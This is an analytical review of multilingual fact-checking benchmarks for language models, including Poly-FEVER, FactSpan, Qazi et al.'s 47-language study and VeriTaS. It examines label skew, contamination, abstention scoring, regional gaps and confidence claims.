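Zhang and colleagues present Poly-FEVER as a test of detecting hallucinations, which are false or invented statements in a model's output. They distinguish this from fact verification, which they define as requiring external evidence. Without retrieval, however, the test is closed-book claim verification, because people wrote FEVER's false claims, mostly by altering true sentences. A model that wrongly accepts one of these claims has not made anything up, and it might never have produced the claim itself.

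Many correct answers may also reflect recall rather than detection, because the claims are old. FEVER is based on a June 2017 copy of Wikipedia and came out in 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT. The models were almost certainly trained on many of the relevant Wikipedia pages, and perhaps on FEVER's claims and labels as well.

Old claims have an advantage for measuring cross-lingual ability. If the facts were in the training data, a model that answers correctly in English but wrongly in Thai has probably failed to use in Thai what it had learned. However, the English claims were online for years before the Thai translations existed. If a model memorised FEVER's labels along with the English wording, its English score is inflated and the gap between the languages looks wider than it is. Peter and colleagues raise the same possibility for MGSM.

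The wording of a FEVER claim can also reveal its verdict. *Query Rewriting for Effective Misinformation Discovery* (2022) cites earlier work showing that negated claims in FEVER are so often false that a system could judge claims as well without the evidence as with it. This pattern mainly helps models trained on FEVER, but it would also help a chatbot that tends to reject negative sentences, though less in languages where the translation obscured or dropped the negation.

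### The subjects of English Wikipedia

All the claims were written in English and then translated into the other ten languages. FEVER's annotators worked from the 50,000 most visited pages of English Wikipedia, and the topics reflect this. Six of the 22 topics are about sport, including American football, motor racing and horse riding. The benchmark therefore includes claims that a Tamil speaker may never need to check, such as those about American football players, but is unlikely to include rumours about Tamil Nadu's politicians.

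Many of these subjects are barely covered in other languages. Ullrich and colleagues looked for Czech versions of the 12,633 Wikipedia articles needed to settle FEVER's claims and found only 6,578. The share is presumably much lower for Amharic, whose Wikipedia is far smaller. Poly-FEVER therefore tests transfer from English more than it tests local knowledge.

*AfrIFact* combines the two designs and also includes Amharic. Annotators wrote 848 health claims in English, based on World Health Organization articles, and native speakers translated them into ten African languages. An automatic metric flagged doubtful translations, which the language teams reviewed. For culture and news, annotators wrote separate claims in each language from local articles.

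The gap between English and the African languages was much larger on the parallel health claims than on the native claims. When models had to find the sentences in a document that bear on a claim, the best score on the parallel claims was 0.79 in English, against an average of 0.41 in the African languages (1 is perfect). On the native claims, the corresponding scores were 0.76 and 0.54, and the score for Shona was higher than for English. The two sets cover different topics, which may explain part of the difference. But testing only the translated claims would have made performance in these languages look considerably worse.

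## FactSpan (2025): extending the claims to 2024

FactSpan includes fact-checks up to 2024, so its claims are more recent than those in X-FACT and Poly-FEVER. This lets researchers compare a model's results on claims from before and after its knowledge cutoff. Saju, Bleier and colleagues built FactSpan for *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* by merging X-FACT with newer ClaimReview records.

FactSpan started with 43,483 older claims, about 12,300 more than X-FACT contains. The extra claims are probably the English PolitiFact claims that Gupta and Srikumar used in a side experiment. If so, all the older English claims in FactSpan come from one fact-checker.

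About 51,000 newer claims came from a feed run by Data Commons, a Google project that publishes public data. Data Commons' *Fact Checks* describes the feed as ClaimReview records that fact-checkers created with Google's markup tool, so it may omit newsrooms that write the markup themselves. Saju and colleagues kept only claims from organisations that the International Fact-Checking Network recognises or the Duke Reporters' Lab lists, which left 43,938.

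They then used language models to filter both halves. GPT-3.5 judged whether each claim contained enough text to be checked. It rejected many good claims, so GPT-4 rechecked the rejected ones. This step removed a little over a fifth of each half. Another prompt removed 5,204 claims that depended on a video, image or recording. Finally, the researchers dropped every language with fewer than 100 claims. This left 61,514 claims in 30 languages, dated from 2007 to 2024.

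The filters let through at least one entry that asserts nothing. The Italian text "Quanto spendono Italia ed Europa per l'immigrazione" (how much Italy and Europe spend on immigration) looks like a headline, but its label is "mostly true". All five models in the study declined to give a verdict on it, which seems like the right response but was not counted as correct.

English makes up 38% of the claims and Portuguese 14%, while Khmer has only 118 claims. Eight languages, including English, Telugu and Hebrew, are new compared with X-FACT. X-FACT's Gujarati, Marathi and Punjabi are no longer included, presumably because too few claims in those languages passed the filters.

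### Five labels reduced to two

FactSpan's labels are true, mostly true, partly false/misleading, mostly false and false. Unlike X-FACT, it has no label for claims that are hard to categorise, so "no verdict" is never a correct answer. For the tests, Saju and colleagues reduced these labels to two, counting "mostly true" as true and both "partly false/misleading" and "mostly false" as false.

The prompt did not include the rule that partly true claims counted as false. The models had to label each statement "true" or "false", or answer "no verdict" if they couldn't reach one. One Brazilian claim was that 2.7 million people in São Paulo were living on an emergency payment of 600 reais that had since fallen to 300. Fact-checkers rated it partly true, so the correct answer was "false". GPT-3.5 answered "false" and was marked correct, while three other models answered "true" and were marked wrong,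 though either answer is defensible. In a regression on GPT-3.5's results, the odds of a correct answer were half as high for partly true claims as for false ones.

The rule also means that most of the correct answers are "false". The size of this majority greatly affects how to interpret the results, but neither the paper nor its supplement gives the share of false claims by year or language, so it has to be estimated from FactSpan's sources. In X-FACT's training data, false and partly true claims together make up 62%. Recent ClaimReview records are much more skewed towards false claims. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) classifies 214,646 of them, from January 2019 to April 2024, as 76.3% false, 19.4% unclear (such as half-truths and claims that lack context) and 4.3% true. Under FactSpan's rule, most of the unclear claims would count as false,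 bringing the total to about 96%.

FactSpan's newer half may have a different mix, because the Data Commons feed covers only part of ClaimReview and the filters removed many claims. But it is probably lopsided too, because Saju and colleagues don't report removing the most one-sided websites, a step X-FACT's builders took.

If these estimates are roughly right, a program that always answered "false" would score close to 80% on FactSpan as a whole, which none of the five models reached. Saju and colleagues compare the models only with a chance level of 50%. They also list precision, recall and F1 among their measures but report only accuracy, so it is unclear how well the models recognised true claims.

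### Accuracy and missing verdicts

Saju and colleagues report that GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, 73.31%, but gave no verdict on 43.02% of the claims. These figures add up to more than 100%, so the accuracy must cover only the claims on which the model gave a verdict. The last two columns of the table show the results converted to shares of all claims.

| Model | Accuracy when it gave a verdict | No verdict | Right, of all claims | Wrong, of all claims |
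|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 43.0% | 41.8% | 15.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.4% | 16.6% | 57.9% | 25.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8% | 10.4% | 57.2% | 32.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.6% | 25.6% | 40.6% | 33.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.4% | 36.7% | 33.8% | 29.5% |

GPT-4o was right on only about 42% of all claims, well behind GPT-3.5, but it was also wrong the least often. Which of the two is better depends on how much worse a wrong verdict is than a missing one. (Later benchmarks have formal ways of scoring this.)

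The accuracy figures are also hard to compare because each model answered a different set of claims. The supplement shows the models' replies to six claims. GPT-4o gave a verdict on only one, a German claim that the coronavirus contains parts of HIV and therefore came from a laboratory, which all five models rejected. It gave no verdict on a claim about Turkish growth rates under different governments, which the other four models wrongly accepted. It also gave none on a claim about Serbian farm exports, which only Mixtral got right. Six claims are a small sample, but if they are typical, GPT-4o's accuracy is high partly because it skipped the hard ones. Comparing the models only on claims that all five answered would remove this problem.

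Surprisingly, the 8-billion-parameter Llama beat the 70-billion one by 9 points. The setup may partly explain this, since the researchers ran the small model on their own server and the large one through Groq, a commercial service. In a follow-up test on newer claims, the small model scored 57.6% in a compressed version on the local server and 61.1% through Groq. Llama 3.3, a newer 70-billion-parameter version, scored 62.5%. Which size scores higher therefore seems to depend on the setup.

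The paper also gives the small Llama's overall accuracy as 62.73% in one place and 63.82% in another. The lower figure matches the average of the model's scores on facts and opinions, and the higher one fits its scores before and after the cutoff, so the researchers may have mixed two versions of the results. The difference is too small to affect any of their conclusions.

### The gap between Serbian and Dutch

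Saju and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 was wrong on 49.9% of the Serbian claims, 46% of the Arabic and 41.9% of the Polish, but on only 12.5% of the Dutch and 17.1% of the German. Arabic and Polish are both widely used online, so a shortage of training text is not an obvious explanation.

The age of the claims may explain part of the gap. X-FACT has 833 Serbian and 1,768 Polish claims, by Kumar and colleagues' count. FactSpan has slightly fewer (804 and 1,660), so most of its claims in these two languages are probably old ones from X-FACT. The Dutch set grew from 166 claims to 1,043 and the German set from 949 to 2,294, so at least 84% of the Dutch claims and 59% of the German ones must be new. If nearly all the new claims are false, a model that tends to answer "false" will do well in Dutch and badly in Serbian.

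The regression suggests that the age of the claims doesn't fully explain the differences between languages. With the year of the claim included, the odds of a correct answer in Polish, Italian and Arabic were still 0.58, 0.50 and 0.43 times those in English. But FactSpan inherits X-FACT's overlap between language and newsroom. The older Polish claims all come from Demagog and the older Arabic ones from Misbar. Other researchers can't easily separate the two effects with the published data, because the fields listed on the dataset's page on the research archive Zenodo, *FactSpan* (2025), include the claim, date, language and verdict, but not the organisation that checked the claim.

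Error rates differed even more between groups of claims defined by several attributes. GPT-3.5 was wrong on 67.6% of Serbian claims from before 2019 that stated facts about the economy or environment, and on 5.2% of German claims from after 2019 that expressed opinions about health. These two groups differ in language, age, topic and style, so comparing them can't show how much of the gap is due to language.

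### Are facts really harder than opinions?

The paper takes its title from the finding that all five models were 10 to 19 points more accurate on claims "expressed as opinions" than on claims "stated as facts". GPT-4o scored 64.8% on facts and 78.8% on opinions, and GPT-3.5 scored 58.2% and 77.1%.

Saju and colleagues suggest that the models rely on cues such as tone, formality and plausibility, which are often enough to judge an opinion. Checking a factual statement more often takes specific knowledge. For example, it is hard to tell from a politician's wording whether an export figure is right.

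The other recorded attributes don't seem to explain the gap either. Based on GPT-3.5's raw error rates, the odds of a correct answer were about 2.6 times as high for opinions as for facts. In the regression, which controlled for other attributes, the ratio was 2.7.

The weak point is the sorting, which was done by GPT-3.5. It classified 60% of the claims as opinions, a high share for a collection of fact-checks, since fact-checkers generally look for statements they can check against evidence. The German claim that the coronavirus contains parts of HIV and the Italian headline about immigration spending are both in the opinion group, although they are plainly factual claims, whether true or false.

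Saju and colleagues checked a random sample of 50 classifications and accepted 48, but some of those 48 are debatable. One is of a claim that Bernie Sanders' health care plan would "empower Republican governors to take away Medicaid". The wording is partisan, but someone could check the claim by reading the plan. If the opinion group contains many partisan attacks and wild rumours, the result may mainly show that models reject implausible claims more easily than plausible ones.

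GPT-3.5 was also one of the tested models, and it had the largest gap of the five. That could be a coincidence, but it would also happen if GPT-3.5 tended to label claims it judged doubtful as opinions. That tendency can't explain the whole pattern, because the other four models had the same kind of gap. A cleaner test would compare each model's answers to the same claim written as a plain statement and as someone's belief. Saju and colleagues also propose experiments on this question.

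### Higher accuracy after the cutoff

Saju and colleagues found that three of the four models whose knowledge cutoff they knew did better on claims that appeared after the cutoff than on earlier ones. A model that relies on its training data should do worse on the later claims, and studies with other claims have found that drop.

| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
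| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | 66.05% | 79.75% |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 72.57% | 80.45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 63.33% | 68.55% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 | about 55% | about 55% |

The researchers offer several explanations. OpenAI may have updated its models with material from after the official cutoff, whereas developers of open models usually leave them unchanged after release. A claim made after the cutoff can also concern an earlier event that the model already knows about. Finally, the models may judge claims by how they sound, which would make knowledge of the event less important.

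In a follow-up test in the supplement, Saju and colleagues collected 3,033 claims from August 2024 to February 2025 and had GPT-4o pick out those about specific events after each model's cutoff. GPT-4o scored 83.5% on claims about such events and 81.7% on the rest, while GPT-3.5 scored 74.6% and 75.1%. Familiarity with the events therefore doesn't seem to explain the high scores. Later updates to the models are also an unlikely explanation, at least for this test, because the researchers used versions dated January and May 2024, which can hardly have learned about events from that autumn.

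The remaining possible explanations are the wording of the claims and the growing share of false claims, though the researchers don't discuss the second. Suppose a model recognises 85% of false claims but only 40% of true ones. If 75% of the claims are false, its accuracy is about 74%. If 95% are false, its accuracy rises to about 83%, although the model is no better at telling true from false. That rise is about the size of GPT-4o's. It would also make sense for GPT-3.5 to gain more, because its earlier cutoff puts more of the recent claims, which are more often false, in the "after" group. The large Llama would stay level if it recognised true and false claims about equally well.

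The mix of verdicts is probably not the only cause, because GPT-3.5's odds of a correct answer still rose by 9.8% with each later year in a regression that partly controlled for the verdict. The subjects of the claims may also have changed. GPT-3.5 was wrong on 21.9% of claims about health and pandemics but 37.1% of those about the economy and environment, so the many pandemic rumours from 2020 onwards could have made recent claims easier.

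Both models failed to give a verdict more often on the newest claims. GPT-4o gave none 51.6% of the time, up from 43%, and GPT-3.5 gave none 34.7% of the time, up from 16.6%. As a share of all claims, GPT-4o was right on about 40%, compared with 42% in the main test, and GPT-3.5 on about 49%, down from 58%. By this measure, neither model did better on newer claims. Saju and colleagues suggest that the models may have recognised that they lacked the necessary knowledge. If so, the knowledge cutoff affected how often the models gave a verdict rather than how accurate their verdicts were.

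### Extensible, but not regularly extended

Saju and colleagues call FactSpan "dynamically extensible" because they published a script that other researchers can use to add claims. The follow-up test shows that Saju's team could collect and process new claims themselves. But in November 2025, the Zenodo page for FactSpan still offered only version 1.0.0, from 25 March 2025, although it described the project's development as active.

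A script is also less useful than a schedule of official releases. Two teams that extend FactSpan in different months will test their models on different claims, and their scores won't be comparable unless they publish the exact versions they used. The filters cause a similar problem because they depend on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a team that replaced these with newer models would probably keep somewhat different claims. A change in scores from one year to the next could then come from either the filters or the news.

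## Qazi et al. (2025): nine models, 47 languages and the scoring of abstentions

In the FactSpan tests, GPT-4o had the highest accuracy partly because it gave no verdict on 43% of the claims. In *Scaling Truth*, Qazi, Khan and colleagues (2025) built their scoring around abstentions, which are replies without a definite verdict. They tested nine models closed-book on 5,000 claims in 47 languages. The models, all long superseded, were Llama 2 in three sizes, Mistral 7B, the larger Mixtral 8x7B, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1-preview. The last is an early reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers.

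### From 302,288 claims to 5,000

The researchers searched Google's database of fact-checks for eight broad subjects, such as health and religion, and noted which publishers appeared. They added the publishers in the Data Commons feed and downloaded all 302,288 claims from the combined list of 250 websites. They kept 137,393 claims with a plain true or false rating (125,215 false and 12,178 true). The final sample has 2,967 false claims and 2,033 true ones, from 174 organisations, dated March 2009 to June 2023.

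True claims make up 41% of the sample but only 9% of the claims it came from. The higher share makes the test more informative, because a program that always answered "false" would score 59% instead of 91%.

Keeping only plain ratings also avoids a problem with FactSpan, which counted partly true claims as false and so marked some defensible answers wrong. But the test can't show whether a model recognises a half-truth, an exaggeration or a true figure used misleadingly. By contrast, DeVerna and colleagues used all six PolitiFact ratings, and *Beyond Benchmarks*, from the fact-checking platform Lenz, had five models rate 1,000 user-submitted claims on a five-point scale.

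The loss is probably uneven across languages too. A newsroom that uses many intermediate ratings loses more claims than one that rates nearly everything false, so the claims left in each language depend partly on how local newsrooms rate them.

Most of the 47 languages have very few claims. English has 1,769, Portuguese 734, Spanish 525 and Hindi 399, while the other 43 average about 37 each. Qazi and colleagues therefore compare only the four languages with the most claims.

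Some claims can't be checked from text alone. One reads "A photo shows Brian Kemp posing with Gregory McMichael", and another refers to "this footage" of a girl with vaccine side effects. FactSpan's builders tried to filter out such claims, but this dataset includes them, and the only sensible reply is that the model can't see the photo or footage. At least one other entry gives away the answer by opening with the statement that an investigation found the claim false.

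### Three lay questions and a fact-checker's instructions

Qazi and colleagues wanted to know how models respond to ordinary users as well as professionals. Three of their four prompts were the claim followed by a short question: "Is this True?", "Is this False?" or "Is this True or False?" They translated the question into the claim's language, so a French claim ended with "Est-ce vrai?"

The fourth prompt puts long English instructions in the system message, which an operator sets before the user writes anything. It tells the model that it is a fact-checker for the International Fact-Checking Network, lists ten things to consider, and asks for "True", "False" or "Other" with an explanation. The model is to answer "True" or "False" only "when absolutely certain".

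The lay prompts produced free text, so two annotators from a group of students and recent graduates coded each reply as true, false or other. The researchers first translated the non-English replies with Google Translate. The annotators' agreement was high, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.84 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

The annotators followed strict coding rules. They coded any reply that called a claim partly true as "other", and did the same with a reply that a South African claim was "likely TRUE". When Llama 2 70B replied that there was "no credible evidence" of collusion between the Clinton Foundation and the comedian John Oliver, they coded the reply as false. When the same model was "not aware of any credible sources" for the claimed arrest of the politician Adam Schiff, they coded the reply as other. The distinction is reasonable, but a user might well take both replies to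 mean that the claim was false.

The coding therefore depends heavily on small differences in wording, which machine translation has to preserve. If the software dropped or added a "probably" when translating from Hindi, both annotators would read the same mistake and agree on the wrong code, so a high kappa can't rule out such errors.

The paper's counts of definite replies show how much the prompt matters. The table gives them as shares of the 5,000 claims. The researchers tested o1-preview with the fact-checker prompt only.

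| Model | "True?" | "False?" | "True or false?" | Fact-checker prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64% | 68% | 76% | 88% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67% | 65% | 74% | 88% |
| Mistral 7B | 45% | 40% | 67% | 98% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52% | 52% | 61% | 69% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 51% | 46% | 49% | 58% |
| GPT-3.5 | 42% | 50% | 61% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 44% | 42% | 38% |
| GPT-4 | 30% | 37% | 31% | 35% |
| o1-preview | – | – | – | 72% |

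Qazi and colleagues conclude that lay prompts lower the models' confidence and accuracy compared with the structured fact-checker prompt, so earlier studies may have overestimated how well chatbots serve ordinary users. The five open models did give fewer definite replies under lay prompts, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o gave more. The fact-checker prompt changes the role, the language of the instructions, the permitted answers and the required certainty at once, so it is hard to tell which change made the difference. Its rule about absolute certainty should have reduced definite replies, but Mistral 7B's rose to 98%, which suggests that the model largely did not follow the rule.

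### What is an abstention worth?

The paper uses three main measures. The certainty rate, c, is the share of all claims on which the model gives a definite verdict. Selective accuracy, s, is the share of those verdicts that are correct. Abstention-friendly accuracy is the share of all claims on which the model is correct or abstains. The model is wrong on a share c(1 − s) of all claims, so abstention-friendly accuracy equals 1 − c(1 − s).

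At the extremes of the reported results, a cautious model has a selective accuracy of 0.89 and a certainty rate of 0.40, while a decisive model has a selective accuracy of 0.60 and a certainty rate of 0.88.

| | Cautious model | Decisive model |
|---|---|---|
| Selective accuracy (s) | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Certainty rate (c) | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Abstention-friendly accuracy, 1 − c(1 − s) | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| Right, of all claims, c × s | 0.36 | 0.53 |

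The model that abstains more often scores much higher on abstention-friendly accuracy, but the one that abstains less often gets many more claims right. The Portuguese results show the same reversal. With the lay prompts, GPT-4 gave a definite verdict on 27% of the claims and was right on 81% of those, while Llama 2 7B gave one on 82% and was right on 63% of those. Of all the Portuguese claims, GPT-4 therefore got about 22% right and 5% wrong, while Llama got about 52% right and 30% wrong.

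Abstention-friendly accuracy gives an abstention the same credit as a correct verdict, so a model that never answered would get a perfect score. It rewards every abstention, even on easily checked claims, although Qazi and colleagues describe it as rewarding "appropriate abstentions". The measure is best read as one minus the share of all claims the model gets wrong. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) call that share "generalized risk" in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*.

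A fairer comparison would penalize errors. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong verdict loses k points. The cautious model then scores 0.356 − 0.044k and the decisive one 0.528 − 0.352k. The cautious model is therefore the better choice if a wrong verdict does more than about 0.56 times as much harm as a correct one does good. A newsroom publishing verdicts would surely set k much higher than that, but one using the model to sort claims for human checkers might not.

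The same scheme determines when a model should answer. If its chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is p − k(1 − p), which is positive when p is above k/(1 + k). This threshold is 50% when k = 1 and 90% when k = 9. The phrase "absolutely certain" does not specify a numerical threshold. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating one, as a confidence target, in the test instructions so that every model follows the same rule.

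Traub and colleagues suggest another way to compare systems, which is to measure errors at every possible threshold and average them. A single threshold can be misleading because a system that looks worse at one may be better at most others. But their method needs a confidence score for each claim, which the free-text replies don't contain.

Even a score of 0 may be too high for an abstention. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent* (2026), inconclusive answers from chatbots also significantly changed people's trust in news. A reader who asks about a true story and gets "I can't verify this" may start to doubt it.

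o1-preview's result is impressive on any of these measures. It gave a definite verdict on 72% of the claims and was right on 84% of those, so it got about 61% of all claims right and 12% wrong. It answered nearly twice as many claims as GPT-4o with the same prompt, and on the claims both answered, their accuracy did not differ significantly. But it cost $88.75 per 1,000 claims in November 2024, compared with $2.22 for GPT-4o and less than $0.10 for the smallest models.

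### Fewer verdicts in Hindi

Qazi and colleagues found that selective accuracy was significantly lower in Portuguese and Hindi than in English, but by at most 4.3%. The certainty rate differed much more. By the paper's counts, the eight models tested with the three lay prompts gave definite verdicts for 67% of the English claims, 58% of the Portuguese, 46% of the Spanish and 30% of the Hindi. GPT-4 did so for 48% of the English claims and 19% of the Hindi ones.

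The small gap in selective accuracy therefore understates the difference in how often users get a correct answer. If selective accuracy were 75% in English and 71% in Hindi, then at these certainty rates the models would be right on 50% of all English claims and 22% of all Hindi claims. Yet their abstention-friendly accuracy would be higher in Hindi, at 91% against 83%. The paper reports that this measure generally rose for non-English claims and presents the rise as a sign of useful caution, but the same rise would appear if the models were simply of little use in Hindi.

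Selective accuracy may also understate the gap because it excludes unanswered claims. If the models answered only the easiest third of the Hindi claims but two-thirds of the English ones, their accuracy on the two groups could be similar even if they knew much less in Hindi.

The reason for the low Hindi rate is uncertain. Each language has its own claims, so the Hindi set could contain more rumours about photos and videos. As in Poly-FEVER, the question is in the same language as the claim, and a model might hedge more in Hindi or write something the annotators couldn't use. The fact-checker prompt keeps the instructions in English, but it differs in too many other ways to show whether the language of the question is the cause.

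### Global North and Global South

For the regional comparison, two students sorted the claims by the place they concerned. If a claim named no place but clearly had a local subject, they used the country of the fact-checker. This left 2,205 claims about the Global North and 2,131 about the Global South. The researchers drew 1,000 from each group, with equal numbers of true and false claims. This balance is a strength because a model's bias towards "false" can't produce a gap between the regions.

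Most models did worse on the Southern claims. Selective accuracy fell by 6.2% to 12.1% for Mixtral, o1-preview and the three Llama models. GPT-4o's fell by 3.9%, which was not statistically significant. Again the larger change was in how often the models answered:

| Model | Definite verdicts, North (of 1,000) | Definite verdicts, South (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 509 | 224 |
| GPT-4 | 482 | 205 |
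| Mixtral 8x7B | 721 | 501 |
| Llama 2 70B | 800 | 598 |
| o1-preview | 781 | 636 |
| Llama 2 7B | 958 | 872 |
| Mistral 7B | 984 | 979 |

(The text of the paper gives slightly different declines for some models, such as about 12 points instead of 9 for the smallest Llama.)

Mixtral's results show how abstention-friendly accuracy can hide a regional gap. Its score on this metric was practically identical for the two regions, so it made about the same number of errors in each. But it gave 220 fewer verdicts on the Southern claims, which means it must have given about 220 fewer correct ones. Its share of correct answers was therefore about 22 points lower for the South.

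Qazi and colleagues suggest that training data skewed towards the Global North may explain the regional gap. That seems likely, and other benchmarks also have regional gaps. But region and language overlap here, since claims about Brazil are mostly in Portuguese and many claims about India are in Hindi. Comparing English claims about India with English claims about the United States would show how much of the gap remains when the language is the same.

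### Lower accuracy after the cutoff

The main sample ends in June 2023, before the October 2023 knowledge cutoff of GPT-4o and o1-preview, so those models may have seen any of its fact-checks in training. To test newer material, Qazi and colleagues collected claims from after November 2023 and drew 1,056 true and 1,056 false ones, keeping the original mix of languages. They used only the fact-checker prompt and compared the results with those for 2,424 claims from before September 2021, the earliest cutoff among the models.

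Selective accuracy was lower on the new claims, though the paper describes performance on the two sets as generally comparable. The small models gave fewer definite verdicts on the new claims, which raised their abstention-friendly accuracy. Both kinds of accuracy fell for the larger models.

FactSpan had the opposite result, which may reflect a growing share of false claims. In Qazi et al., that share falls from 57% in the older set to 50% in the new one. A model that recognises false claims better than true ones could lose a few points from that shift alone, so part of a small decline could be unrelated to the cutoff.

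### Do small models overestimate themselves?

Qazi and colleagues conclude that the models resemble people with the Dunning-Kruger effect. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022) describe this effect in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* as the tendency of people with low ability to overestimate their ability. Qazi and colleagues measure actual ability by selective accuracy and perceived ability by the certainty rate. On these measures, small models combine low ability with high confidence, while large models combine high ability with low confidence. The researchers warn that organisations with little money, which tend to use small models, will get the most overconfident tools.

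The two measures are not independent, however. Two models might be able to judge the same 40% of claims correctly and only guess at the rest. If one answers only the claims it can judge, its certainty rate is 40% and its selective accuracy is 100%. If the other answers every claim and guesses right half the time, its certainty rate is 100% and its selective accuracy is 70%. Although the models have the same knowledge, the second would look less able and more confident.

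Qazi and colleagues partly answer this. The pattern persisted when they measured ability by scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, which don't depend on how often a model abstains from judging claims. It also persisted on the claims that every model answered, although these were only 333 to 846 of the 5,000, depending on the prompt. So the less able models in this group probably did answer more readily, but these results don't show whether that was because they were more confident.

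Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, provide the best evidence on this question. They gave models multiple-choice questions, first without and then with the option to abstain, and estimated confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the answers. Low confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second. They also altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. The model abstained on 66.5% of the questions when they pushed it towards low confidence, and on 7% when they pushed it towards high confidence.

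Confidence therefore affects whether a model answers, which supports using the certainty rate as a rough sign of confidence. But the rate also depends on the model's threshold, the level of confidence at which it switches from abstaining to answering. GPT-4o's threshold was high, at about 77%. Across the four models in the main analysis, abstention rates ranged from 27% to 82%, and Kumaran and colleagues think models differ in how heavily they weigh errors. Two equally confident models can have very different certainty rates if one has a stricter threshold.

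Instructions also change the rate. A prompt that made GPT-4o abstain when unsure had little effect on Gemma until the researchers reworded it. Mistral 7B's rise from 40% to 98% in the fact-checking test is hard to explain by a change in the model's confidence in its knowledge, since the claims were the same. With the "Is this False?" prompt, Mistral 7B answered less often than GPT-4o.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o all come from OpenAI, which may have trained them to hedge, so comparisons within one model family are more convincing. Their results are mixed. The 70-billion-parameter Llama answered less often than the smaller Llama models with every prompt. Mixtral answered less often than Mistral 7B with two prompts and more often with the other two. o1-preview, one of the most accurate models, also answered more often than most of the large models.

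Overestimation could be tested directly by asking each model how likely it is to be right and comparing that figure with its accuracy. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) did this for six models on questions about 37 programming languages. Overconfidence was greater in weaker models and in rare languages such as COBOL. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* tested 12 models, and the better ones tended to state lower confidence. Qwen2-7B was 46% accurate and 75.5% confident, while GPT-4o was 73.8% accurate and 63% confident. These results make the conclusion of Qazi et al. more plausible, although neither study used fact-checkers' claims.

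Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that models stated up to 26% more confidence in their own answers than in identical answers presented as the user's. A gap between confidence and accuracy doesn't need a psychological explanation. If every model's stated confidence were 75% regardless of the test, weak models would be overconfident and strong ones underconfident. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern across tests, with models overconfident on hard ones and underconfident on easy ones. *Skill and self-knowledge* attributes the Dunning-Kruger effect in people almost entirely to performance scores rather than poor self-assessment.

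The certainty rate is more useful for comparing languages within one model, because the developer and the prompt's wording stay roughly the same. GPT-4's rate fell from 48% in English to 19% in Hindi, which may well reflect lower confidence if the two sets of claims were equally checkable and translation preserved the hedges in the replies. Using the same claims in each language and a fixed set of answer options would remove most of that doubt.

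## VeriTaS (2026): new claims every quarter, and how new they are

FactSpan came with a script for adding claims but no schedule. For VeriTaS, Rothermel and colleagues have committed to adding claims every quarter until at least the end of 2028, so that researchers can test a model on claims that appeared after its training ended. The benchmark has 25,000 claims in 54 languages, with 1,000 claims for each quarter from January 2020 to March 2026. Nearly half of the claims come with images or videos.

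Such frequent updates are feasible because language models do almost all of the work. They clean up the claims, derive the verdicts and write most of the true claims, so the quality of their output limits the quality of the benchmark.

### From 398,000 records to 25,000 claims

The pipeline has seven stages. The last column of the table shows how much material each one passed on.

| Stage | What happens | Output |
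|---|---|---|
| 1 | Collect ClaimReview records from Google, Data Commons and the fact-checkers' own sites | 398,000 records |
| 2 | Keep only recognised fact-checkers | 335,000 records |
| 3 | Download the full fact-checking articles | 208,000 records |
| 4 | Find the posts, images and videos in which the claims first appeared | 94,000 records |
| 5 | Rewrite the claims so that they make sense on their own | 72,000 claims |
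| 6 | Derive a standard verdict from each article | 36,000 claims |
| 7 | Turn false claims into true ones | 17,000 true claims |

The totals shrink partly because, from the third stage on, Rothermel and colleagues stopped processing records once they had enough material. They then drew the 1,000 claims per quarter from the claims left at the end, preferring those with images or videos.

The biggest real loss is in the fourth stage. Only 13.3% of ClaimReview records link to where the claim appeared, so a model searches the fact-checking article for a link. The pipeline could not download any original or archived version for about 105,000 records, more than half of those processed. This loss probably favours claims from public social media posts over those from speeches or private messages. Facebook accounts for 39% of the appearances and X for 20%.

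In the fifth stage, models rewrite each claim in its original language, using at most 70 words and referring to any attached image or video. Another check removes claims that still reveal their verdict, as some do in the dataset of Qazi and colleagues.

The news agency AFP supplies 24% of the claims, more than any other organisation. X-FACT excluded AFP partly because its ratings are wordy, but VeriTaS can include it because it takes its verdicts from the articles.

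### Verdicts from a panel of four models

A fact-checker may use the same rating for a doctored photo, a real photo with a wrong caption and a plain false statement. VeriTaS separates these faults. A panel of four models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick) reads the fact-checking article and answers up to four questions:

- Is the image or video authentic?
- Does the claim present it in the right context?
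- Is the text of the claim true?
- Does the claim leave out something important?

Each answer is a number from −1 (certainly not acceptable) to 1 (certainly acceptable), in steps of one third, where 0 means there is not enough information. The pipeline averages the four models' answers and discards the claim if the answers differ by more than 1. Rothermel and colleagues call the claim's overall score its integrity, which is the lowest of the scores for context, truth and completeness. For example, a claim with a correctly described photo (1) and a true text (1) that omits a crucial fact (−2/3) has an integrity of −2/3. Authenticity does not count directly, so a claim with an AI-generated image can have high integrity if it presents the image as AI-generated.

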